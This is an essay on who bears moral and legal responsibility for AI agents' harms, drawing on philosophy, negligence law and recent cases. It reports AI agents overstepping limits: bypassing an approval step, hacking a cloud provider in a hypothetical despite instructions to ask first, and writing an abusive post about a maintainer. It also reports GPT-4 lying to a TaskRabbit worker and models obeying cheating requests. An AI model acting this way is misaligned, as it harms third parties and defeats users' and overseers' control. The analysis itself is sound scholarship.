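# Responsibility for the actions of AI agents, and when an AI system counts as an independent agent

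## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, that pursues an objective over many steps without a human choosing each one. The objective is the result a person tells the agent to bring about, such as booking a restaurant, fixing a bug or finding a cheaper supplier. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars, and individuals use them as personal assistants. Agents sometimes harm people while pursuing their objectives, and those people want to know who is responsible. A natural answer is whoever set the objective. There are good reasons for this answer, but it is much more plausible on some meanings of "responsible" than on others. It also assumes that the agent serves someone else's ends, which may not be true of every system people build.

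### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. By itself the model can only write, so engineers surround it with other software, called scaffolding. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) sorts what scaffolding adds into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means that the model breaks a large task into smaller ones, often because its prompt includes an instruction to work step by step. Memory is storage outside the model, from which the agent retrieves what it needs for the task. Tools are links to other programs, such as a search engine, a company's files or a payment service.

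These parts run in a loop. The model receives the objective, any standing instructions and a list of the tools, and writes out an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next action. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or something outside stops it. The steps can be very small. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers, academics and company representatives that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together, describes agents that operate a computer screen. For these agents, the model receives a screenshot and outputs a click at a pair of coordinates, and separate software performs the click.

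The important part for responsibility is what happens when a step fails. A conventional script stops with an error when it reaches a locked file. An agent passes the error message back to the model as another result, and the model writes another action, possibly one that nobody anticipated. A sub-goal is an aim that the agent takes up only as a means to another aim. In Kolt's example, a user asks for a holiday abroad, and the agent has to work out the destination, itinerary, flights and visa.

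How much agents do without human supervision depends on the product, and the trend is towards less supervision. AutoGPT, an early agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, needed the user's consent for certain actions, but its developers planned to relax that requirement over time. OpenClaw, a recent personal assistant, has broad access to the user's device by default. The IMDA group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering's approval before the change went live. While he was off work in a different time zone, the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

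### Where people make the choices

People choose nearly everything that produces an agent's steps, though not the individual steps themselves. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent on top of it, and these are often two separate organisations. Developers select the training data, test for unsafe behaviour and decide which tools the agent has. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, which cover what data it can read, what data it can change or delete, and which actions need human approval. The user gives the agent a particular task, adds context and limits, and may be able to watch or approve what it does. Someone who installs an assistant on a private laptop is usually both user and deployer.

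Permissions and instructions are easy to confuse, but they constrain an agent in very different ways. A spending limit at the bank holds regardless of what the model writes, because ordinary code enforces it. An instruction such as "Ask me before you buy anything" is part of the text given to the model, and it works only to the extent that training has made the model follow such instructions.

### The midnight class

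The IMDA paper includes a hypothetical case that tests this difference. A company, Y, sells a personal assistant that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Y's terms allow everyday uses such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. In the terms, Y also tells users that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that they remain responsible for what it does.

Alice uses the assistant for daily chores. She gives it a link to a document containing her name, phone number and the details of a credit card with a payment limit. A cloud provider, Z, hosts the document. With every new task, Alice also tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise. Her examples are purchases and sensitive data that she has not already cleared.

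One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class. Registration opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has the usual security measures. The break-in lengthens Z's outage and costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and thieves use the leaked details to steal some of those customers' identities.

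Before the break-in, the agent produced a chain of thought, the text that many models write before acting. The agent wrote that the break-in was high-impact and therefore something to raise with Alice. It then wrote that Alice was asleep and that the class might soon fill up.

The case is well built because no party in it is obviously careless. Alice set limits, Z had ordinary defences, and Y had warned its customers. The agent was also pursuing Alice's goal, which was a place in the class.

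### Causing the harm

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates several senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility, the least demanding sense, means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. The paper suggests testing for it with the NESS condition ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

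Possible causes of the break-in include Alice's instruction, the way the developer trained the model, the browser tool, the gap in Z's defences and the maintenance outage. Whether each counts as a cause depends on what would have happened without it, which investigators could partly find out by rerunning the agent under changed conditions. There can be several causes, and they need not be people, so both the outage and the agent can count.

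So identifying what caused a harm does little to settle who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent we blame for it. An adult who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect may not be to blame either. On Porter and colleagues' account, causing the harm is necessary for both moral responsibility and liability, but far from sufficient.

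### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility means being open to praise, blame or a demand for reasons because of what one did. Philosophers usually attach two conditions to it, control and knowledge, which go back to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle calls an act voluntary when its "moving principle" is in the person who acts and that person knows the circumstances. He reaches this definition by considering what people pardon, namely acts done under compulsion or through ignorance. An act is compelled when its moving principle lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries somebody off. Pressure alone does not make an act compelled. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would rather keep it, but they choose to throw it, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary. Ignorance excuses when it concerns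 the particular circumstances, as with a man who let off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked.

Aristotle adds two points that apply to machines that keep running after someone starts them. First, people can still be responsible for something they can no longer control, if they could control it earlier. A man who has ruined his health by ignoring his doctors cannot simply decide to be well, and someone who has thrown a stone cannot call it back, but both could have acted differently at the start. Second, ignorance can be a person's own fault. Aristotle cites laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders because they could have stayed sober, and he says the same of people who are ignorant through carelessness, since they could have taken care.

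The modern version is close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as each necessary and together sufficient for moral responsibility. For Porter and colleagues, a person had control if they were practically able to choose not to cause the outcome, and knowledge if they did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, Porter and colleagues also require the person to have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect of one another.

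In Alice's case, control depends on what each party could have done, and when. Alice could have booked the class herself or stayed up until midnight. Once she was asleep she could do nothing, so only the facts from earlier in the day matter to her control. Y could perhaps have built the agent so that ordinary code blocked certain actions until Alice confirmed them. The developer could have exercised control during training and testing, long before Alice became a customer.

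Knowledge is harder to analyze. The encyclopedia entry divides it into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives, though philosophers dispute whether all four are needed. In the entry's example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless he had ignored the warning sign above it.

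Philosophers disagree about how specifically John must have foreseen the result. Some hold that he must have believed that an event of that particular kind, a broken arm, could follow. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. This difference matters a great deal for AI agents. Hardly anyone who asks an agent to get them a place in a class expects a burglary at a cloud provider. Many people who have read a warning like Y's do expect the agent to do something odd now and then, although that is not the same as expecting it to harm strangers. The warning is also evidence that Y itself foresaw unexpected actions, at least under that description, because it told its customers to expect them.

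The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for some earlier act that left them ignorant, such as throwing away the manual. But they are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew what they were doing at the time, or were ignorant because of a still earlier fault, and so on. If the argument works, far fewer people deserve blame than most people suppose.

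Critics answer with cases like the babysitter who forgets that an infant has an allergy and feeds it the wrong food. She seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy at the time. They also object that if only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. That objection looks particularly strong for AI agents, whose main attraction is that the user can stop thinking about the task. So the relevant facts include what was on Alice's mind when she typed the instruction, what she already knew about such assistants, and what she could have learned with ordinary care.

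### Answering and paying

Answerability means being the one others can rightly ask to explain and justify what happened. It is closely related to moral responsibility, and Porter and colleagues treat the demand for reasons as part of moral responsibility. On their account, it is reasonable to ask for someone's reasons if an outcome came from that person's voluntary choice. But being answerable is different from being to blame, because a good answer can end the matter. Z should ask whoever set up the relevant part of the arrangement. Alice can explain why she delegated the booking and what limits she set. Y can explain why the approval rule depended on a line in a prompt, and the developer can explain what it tested. None of them can give their reason for the break-in, because none of them chose it. The only thing resembling a reason is in the agent's chain of thought, and IMDA cautions that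 such text may not accurately reflect the process that led to the action.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. In negligence, the main route to compensation in common-law countries, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that this sort of harm fell within the duty. Here, the outcome would depend on how closely Alice, Y and the developer were each connected to Z and to the strangers whose documents leaked, and on what a reasonable user or company would have done in their place. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Countries combine these rules differently, so who has to pay for the break-in could vary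 from one country to another.

### Two questions

One question is who is responsible today, in each of these senses, for what an agent like Alice's does. The candidates are all humans or organisations. IMDA starts from the position that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully be held to account, and Porter and colleagues also exclude AI systems from moral and legal responsibility.

The other question is what would make the agent independent, meaning that its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, are its own and not merely ones a person assigned to it. In the story, breaking into the server was a sub-goal that served another sub-goal, getting Alice's details, which in turn served the objective she had set. A surprising choice of means is therefore weak evidence of independence, though it may be good evidence that the agent is poorly controlled. Even an independent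 agent might not be responsible for what it does. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems are moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers they cite point to a lack of consciousness, of understanding, or of the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. These are different deficits, and a future system might overcome one of them and still have the rest.

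## Why would the person who sets the objective answer for what the agent does?

The argument is short enough to write out in full:

1. The agent would not have done what it did if the person had not given it an objective and set it going.
2. The agent has no ends of its own, so whatever it does is a means to the person's objective.
3. Someone who sets a thing going in pursuit of their own end answers for what it does in pursuit of that end.
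4. So the person answers for whatever the agent does.

Premise 1 is usually true. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, even if agents have no ends of their own, because an argument about means and ends doesn't cover mistakes. An agent that misreads a folder name and deletes a year of someone's photographs isn't using the deletion as a means to anything. Premise 3 is the moral premise, and people accept it for different reasons: the person started the process, chose the end, exposed others to a risk, or took on a role that carries a duty of care. These reasons cover different harms and sometimes make different people responsible, though they are easy to confuse.

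### Four grounds

If a person is responsible for what an agent does because they started the process, they are responsible for everything it does, however bizarre, since none of it would have happened otherwise. This reasoning is too broad, because the developer who trained the model and the company that rents out the servers are causes in the same way. Even the maintenance outage was a cause when Alice's assistant broke into the cloud provider, so being a cause is not enough to be to blame. The reasoning also leaves out people who started nothing, such as an employee who inherits a running agent from a departing colleague and ignores the complaints about it.

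Choosing the end is a narrower ground for responsibility. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get a tenant out by the end of the month, and the agent sends threats. The landlord chose the result that made threats useful, and it would hardly matter if a secretary had typed the instruction. This ground covers harm that is the objective and, more controversially, harm used as a means to it. It does not cover the deleted photographs, because their loss was neither.

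In the case of the photographs, the ground for responsibility is risk. Whoever gives a fallible system permission to delete files exposes people to losing them, whatever the objective is. Responsibility then depends on what a reasonable person would expect to go wrong, how bad it would be, and what preventing it would have required. Developers and deployers often know more about these risks than users do, so they may bear more responsibility on this ground. It doesn't cover harms that nobody could have expected. If it requires carelessness, it also doesn't cover harms from a risk that was worth taking and that everyone managed properly.

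Holding a role is a different basis for responsibility because its duties continue after the agent is started. A ship's captain, for example, is answerable for the ship even while asleep. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes something similar for AI agents. Every agent that acts in public would have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorised what it may do, can stop it at any time and remains answerable even if it exceeds its authority. Schiavi wants to prevent "responsibility laundering", his term for people blaming the bot for what they set up. The person in the role is answerable for failing to watch the agent, intervene or put things right, and anyone injured knows whom to ask. Holding the role does not by itself make a person blameworthy. This basis for responsibility is also hard to apply when nobody has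 accepted the role, although one could argue that anyone who releases an agent among strangers accepts it by doing so.

### The start button

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that responsibility depends almost entirely on who started the process. He begins with a test that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. The testers had nudged the model at several points, including towards TaskRabbit, but according to Calderonio nobody had instructed it to lie. He asks whether the lie was something the machine did or merely part of a process that people had started.

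Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without staff, except that a human must press a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. In the first scenario, everything goes to plan, and he holds the person who pressed the button responsible for the car. In the second, a part is missing, and the robots build a makeshift component out of other parts rather than halting. The finished car works but differs from the blueprint.

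Calderonio concedes that holding the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a harmful result in the second scenario "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. He also denies that the robots decided anything, since they were running a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning. Yet he concludes that the human who presses the button "assumes full responsibility for the system's output", which is hard to reconcile with his concession.

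Calderonio connects the two through a claim about foresight. In a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. The commander had a choice about activating it and could foresee that an autonomous system might make errors. Calderonio concludes that pressing the button contains the "last relevant will" behind the death. But this argument bases responsibility on foreseeable risk. Someone also has to press a button to start a washing machine, and nobody blames that person for a freak electrical fire. The commander seems blameworthy because the danger was foreseeable.

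Calderonio has a second aim, which is to show that an AI system is not an agent at all. He considers several objections:

- A car factory has one purpose and general AI has many. He imagines a factory that makes any object on request, and points out that somebody still has to press the button and name the object.
- People and animals respond to outside triggers as well. He answers that an organism will act without a trigger and can override one. Someone whose alarm goes off can stay in bed.
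- A programmer could add a clause that makes the system refuse instructions at random. Then, he says, the refusal carries out the programmer's will.
- People delegate tasks to AI systems, and delegation seems to need an agent at the other end. He replies that delegation normally involves acceptance. A program cannot decline, so the person has only activated it.
- Large models develop abilities that nobody programmed. He answers that they still need an input before they can use any of them.

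The replies about the alarm clock and about delegation change the test from whether a system needs someone to start it to whether it can refuse. A patient under general anaesthetic does nothing until the anaesthetist brings her round, but what she does that evening is still her own action, because she has her own aims and can turn down other people's. Needing to be started therefore doesn't settle whether something is an agent. Being given a purpose doesn't settle it either, since a courier gets each day's addresses from somebody else and is still an agent.

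Current models refuse some requests. If every such refusal is really the programmer's, that must be because of where the model's aims came from. Courtenage (2023) defends this view in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. He grants that machines may choose their actions but holds that they aren't responsible for them, because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choices. That may be right, but it needs a theory of what makes a goal one's own, because the fact that designers set a machine's goal doesn't settle whether the goal is the machine's own.

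Agents that start other agents further weaken the argument that pressing the button makes a person responsible. Suppose Alice's assistant launches a second agent to watch for cancellations, and the second launches a third. Software started two of the three agents. Calderonio can trace the chain back to Alice, but then only the chain as a whole needs a human start, and not each operation in it. Every child is also at the end of a chain that other people started. Calderonio anticipates this comparison and replies that children outgrow their parents' control, whereas an AI system needs a fresh activation every time. That reply is less convincing for an agent that schedules its own next run, because one human instruction can be followed by months of activity. An important difference remains, since the owner can usually still switch the agent off. But this is control after the start, so it supports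 a continuing duty rather than the idea that starting the agent is enough.

Calderonio leaves open whether the person who sets the objective is responsible for results that appear months or years later, after a long chain of events. He is inclined to think so, but he grants that this fits badly with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

The responsibility of the person who sets the objective does not depend on whether the system is an agent. Someone who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer is fully an agent.

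### Tools and servants

The view that computers are tools, and that responsibility stays with the people around them, is older than language models. Deborah Johnson formulated it carefully in *Computer Systems* (2006). She uses a traditional account in which an action requires an agent whose mental states, including an intention to act, cause outward behaviour that can help or harm somebody. She thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the mental one.

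Johnson distinguishes computer systems from rocks because a designer has deliberately "poised" them to respond to inputs in certain ways, and a user supplies the inputs for purposes of their own. She therefore sees a designer, an artifact and a user at work whenever a computer does something. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. Neither the soldiers nor the designer intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. Her other example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns better techniques as it goes. The designer and the user may eventually have no idea how it gets in, but Johnson says this doesn't change the analysis and means only that both are engaging in "risky behavior".

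This is a good answer to the excuse that someone didn't know what the system would do, since launching it without knowing can itself be careless. Johnson's account also makes the designer a candidate for responsibility alongside the person who sets the objective, because the designer has a part in every action the system takes part in. But her examples, landmines and computer worms, favour her account because the harm they do is the kind they were made to do. An assistant that books classes is a harder case because it isn't made to do harm. Johnson also considers machines that take their input from other machines, and answers that people designed those machines and put them in place for human purposes. That was a safer assumption in 2006 than it is for agents that can launch other agents halfway through a task.

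Joanna Bryson (2010) argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and her definition of a robot is broad enough to include a digital assistant. She sees no more reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a dishwasher. When a tool causes damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, though the fault may lie with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made.

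Part of her case is practical. She asks which way of thinking about robots is accurate and which one people ought to adopt, and she worries about what happens when organisations let machines take over responsibility. For example, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages and lowered the standard of service that anyone can hold it to. This is a good reason to keep people answerable even if the philosophy of agency turns out to be complicated.

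The weak point in this argument is that "we" includes everyone who shaped the agent, not only Alice. Bryson writes that all robots' goals derive from us, and in a later post on Freedom to Tinker, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, that humans have "full authorship" over robots' goals and motivations. That may be true of humans collectively, but Alice wrote only a few sentences, and the developer's training produced nearly everything else that shaped the agent's behaviour. If responsibility comes from authorship, most of the responsibility for the break-in isn't hers.

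A tool may also change how its user behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that technologies are "active mediators" that shape what people perceive and do. A search engine, for instance, affects what its users see by ordering the results. If this is also true of agents, the way a person hands over a task might affect what they are willing to ask for.

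### Asking without saying so

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in experiments using a standard measure of cheating. Ten times over, a participant privately sees a die roll, reports a number and earns one US cent per point reported. Participants can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

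In the first study, the team randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them. The second group wrote an explicit rule for what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. The third trained it by picking one of three sets of example data: one honest, one with occasional cheating, and one in which every report was a six. The fourth only set a goal, on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" with five notches in between. A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation conditions choose whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first study.

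| How the person gave the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for every roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set a broad goal | about 15% |

The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, who had expected people writing explicit rules to behave much as they would on their own. The bigger result, in the last row, is that honesty nearly vanished when people could ask for money without mentioning a lie, even though the task and the payoffs were the same throughout. The team had to define honesty slightly differently in each condition, because setting a dial is not the same as reporting a number, but the main findings also held when they compared the reported numbers directly.

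If people were excused whenever the agent, rather than they, chose the wrongful step, participants who turned the dial towards profit would have the best excuse. Those who wrote "if it's a two, report a six" would have the worst, although both groups wanted the same few cents. The excuse would reward the vague instructions that went with the most cheating. The people with the dial also couldn't plausibly plead ignorance, because misreporting was the only way to raise the profit, and turning the dial towards profit makes sense only to someone who has at least half noticed that.

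The experiment does not show that a broad objective is suspicious in itself. An agent can get Alice a place in a class honestly, and honest methods are normal in most jobs. "I never told it to do that" is a poor defence when the person could see that the objective rewarded wrongdoing, but a better one when they had no reason to think so.

The later studies point to a risk in delegating to machines, which carried out requests to cheat more often than people did. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the team found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and many refused to cheat even though they were paid to follow instructions. Across this study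 and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In the tax task, the machines carried out around 60%.

Those models are old, and their successors may behave differently. But a human subordinate who might refuse an order is a safeguard that the person giving orders doesn't have to set up. Replacing the subordinate with software that nearly always complies removes that safeguard, so whoever does it has reason to add another. In the experiments, the most effective substitute was a sentence at the end of the instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting the die. Adding such a sentence is easy, but the person writing the instructions has to know in advance what to prohibit.

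### The Matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the changes to stand behind any new code. In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a code submission from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw software. The agent then published an angry post about his character, as he recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his past contributions and constructed a story of hypocrisy and selfishness.

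The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published parts of the operator's statement in a follow-up, available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to act as an autonomous scientific coder that finds bugs in open-source projects, fixes them and submits the fixes. They had told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, so it largely started its own runs. They had also told it to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, which hosts the projects. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

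A file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It also contained an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator says they don't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

None of this is easy to verify. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. But he also notes that the operator is anonymous and could have made up the whole statement, including the file.

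If the operator directed the attack, choosing the end is enough to make them responsible, and the other grounds hardly matter. If they didn't, which is more likely, the four grounds lead to different answers. The operator certainly started the process, which makes them a cause of the attack and little more. They chose fixing bugs as the end. The attack may have been a means to that end, since Shambaugh read it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, but shaming someone is an unusual way to fix a bug. The second assignment, the blog, matters more, because a public post about the rejected submission was very close to what the operator had asked for, even if the abuse in it was not.

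The risk the operator took is a stronger reason to hold them responsible. They let a program publish posts about real people without anyone reading them first, even though it had a combative personality and could edit the file that defined it. The operator may not have foreseen a researched attack on a named volunteer. One commentator whom Shambaugh quotes calls the configuration very tame, with nothing in it about being malicious, and Shambaugh himself says that this type of attack had not happened before. But a false or insulting post about someone was a fairly obvious possibility, and reading the posts before they went up would have been an easy precaution. It makes little difference here whether the operator or the agent wrote the worst lines in the file, because the operator had left it open to editing.

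The role ground applies most clearly to what happened next. The agent told its operator about the negative reaction, and the operator says that their whole response was "you should act more professional". By then they knew about the problem and didn't have to foresee it. They could have taken the post down and stopped the agent, but the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Their statement explains the technical setup and describes the project as a kind of social experiment. It doesn't explain why the agent was left running, and the operator's anonymity makes it difficult to press them for an answer.

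## Does the person still answer when the agent chose the means?

Most users ask for harmless things, which gives them a better excuse than a landlord who wants a tenant gone. Alice wanted a place in a class, and the agent came up with breaking into the cloud provider. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of AI breaches the same way, with humans defining the objective and agents improvising the means. If Alice had asked a friend to sign her up and the friend had broken into a server to do it, hardly anyone would blame her for the break-in. It seems unfair to blame her just because she asked software instead.

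The legal version of this objection concerns causation. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems can act in ways nobody programmed or entirely foresaw, and that this weakens the direct connection between what people intend and what the system does. According to Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'*, a manufacturer could argue in its defence, in both civil and criminal cases, that the AI's unexpected act broke the chain of causation.

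### Free acts and go-betweens

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, sets out the principle that a free, informed and deliberate act by another person usually breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm that followed. Lawyers call this an intervening act. In one of the book's examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire, but if a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger caused it. A natural event breaks the chain only when it is an extraordinary coincidence, such as a tree falling on a man just after somebody has knocked him down.

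A person who acts under threat, by mistake or without understanding what they are doing doesn't break the chain of causation. Criminal lawyers call such a person an innocent agent and treat whoever used them as the one who committed the crime. In an English case from 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, although the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

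An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. What it does depends on what somebody asked for, which isn't true of the breeze. If Hart and Honoré's adjectives are treated as a checklist, Alice's agent fits them fairly well. Nobody threatened or deceived it. Its chain of thought included the fact that the break-in was high-impact and then a reason for going ahead, though that text may not be a fair guide to what produced the action.

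But Hart and Honoré wrote the checklist for adult humans. They could assume that an adult can understand the reasons against an act, refuse to do it and answer for it afterwards. People excuse the man with the cigarette once the stranger has poured the petrol in large part because the stranger has those abilities. If an AI agent lacks them, its choice does not break the causal chain, however ingenious it was. The same is true of the nurse's five-year-old, who also chose to give the baby the medicine. So current agents seem closest to innocent go-betweens, though a future agent with those abilities might not be.

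The objection that this classification is designed to leave a human to blame has some merit, since legal judgements about causation have never depended only on physical facts. But Alice's excuse is inconsistent, because it requires the agent to count as a person when she explains herself and as a machine when the cloud provider sends its bill.

English lawyers seem to be moving the same way. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. They could be liable when the AI acts autonomously, unless the harm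 was unforeseeable. This is roughly Hart and Honoré's distinction applied here, since the human wrongdoer's act breaks the chain of causation and the AI's does not. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons points out that the statement isn't binding, but she expects it to influence the courts.

All this is not enough to support the objective-setter argument. In *R v Michael*, the innocent agents carried out the act, but the guilty intention was the mother's. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, explicitly requires that whoever causes an innocent person to commit the act has the state of mind the offence requires. A fraudster who has an agent empty bank accounts meets that condition, but Alice doesn't, because she never wanted anyone to break into anything. If she is to blame at all, it must be for carelessness, which depends on what she should have expected.

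### What kind of harm?

In negligence law, as Abungu (2026) explains, a defendant is liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result of their breach of duty. The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but courts don't usually require anyone to have foreseen the exact course of events.

The standard illustration is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the vapour exploded, badly burning one of them. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but it was easy to predict that a child might burn himself on an unguarded paraffin lamp, and this was enough to make the defendant liable.

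A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable and would have burned anyone standing nearby. There was no harmful splash, but shortly afterwards a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a bystander. The employer was not liable. The two decisions are hard to reconcile unless one describes the harm more broadly in the Edinburgh case ("burns") than in the factory case ("burns from a splash").

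The same choice of how broadly to describe the harm arises for AI agents, and it can decide the case. A description as broad as "the agent does something unexpected" makes every harm foreseeable, while one as narrow as "the agent breaks into this company's servers during maintenance" makes none foreseeable. A sensible description is somewhere in between, perhaps "the agent gets past somebody's security to reach what it needs". How foreseeable that is depends on what Alice said and what she knew.

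Suppose first that her instruction is narrow: "At midnight, open this page and fill in the form with these details. If anything doesn't work, stop and wake me." She should expect mistakes, such as a double booking or a charge for the wrong class. She has no reason to expect a break-in, and she told the agent to stop in the situation that led to one. People can still ask her what she did, but she has a good answer, and the harder questions are for whoever built an agent that can ignore an instruction to stop. Alice's instruction in the original story is fairly similar, because she told her assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive.

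Suppose Alice types only, "Get me into that class." She has left the means open, so she should expect the agent to try something else if the obvious route fails. It might open an account she didn't want or pester the gym's staff. Whether she should also expect it to get past somebody's security depends on what ordinary users know about agents at the time. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the UK Taskforce's criteria as the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision it had or should have had. These criteria concern developers and deployers, but Alice is also a deployer if she installed the assistant and chose its permissions. She does badly on autonomy and supervision because she let it run all night, though she has a reasonable excuse on capabilities if she has only ever seen it book restaurants.

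She no longer has that excuse if she has ignored a warning. Suppose that a week earlier the assistant told her it had found her a restaurant table by getting into the restaurant's booking system through an unprotected page, and she thanked it. Tonight she types the same request as before, but she now knows what this agent does when something blocks it. She had reason to expect it to do something like getting past somebody's security, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible for the cloud provider's losses, even if she didn't foresee the provider, the outage or the document.

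The thieves who used the leaked documents acted freely, knowingly and deliberately in the full human sense, which would normally break the chain of causation. But the law makes an exception when the purpose of the neglected precaution was to guard against such people. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who went out leaving a client's front door unlocked had to pay for what a thief took. Keeping thieves away from private documents is one of the main reasons for securing them, so the exception could well apply to the identity thefts too.

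### What people say about blame

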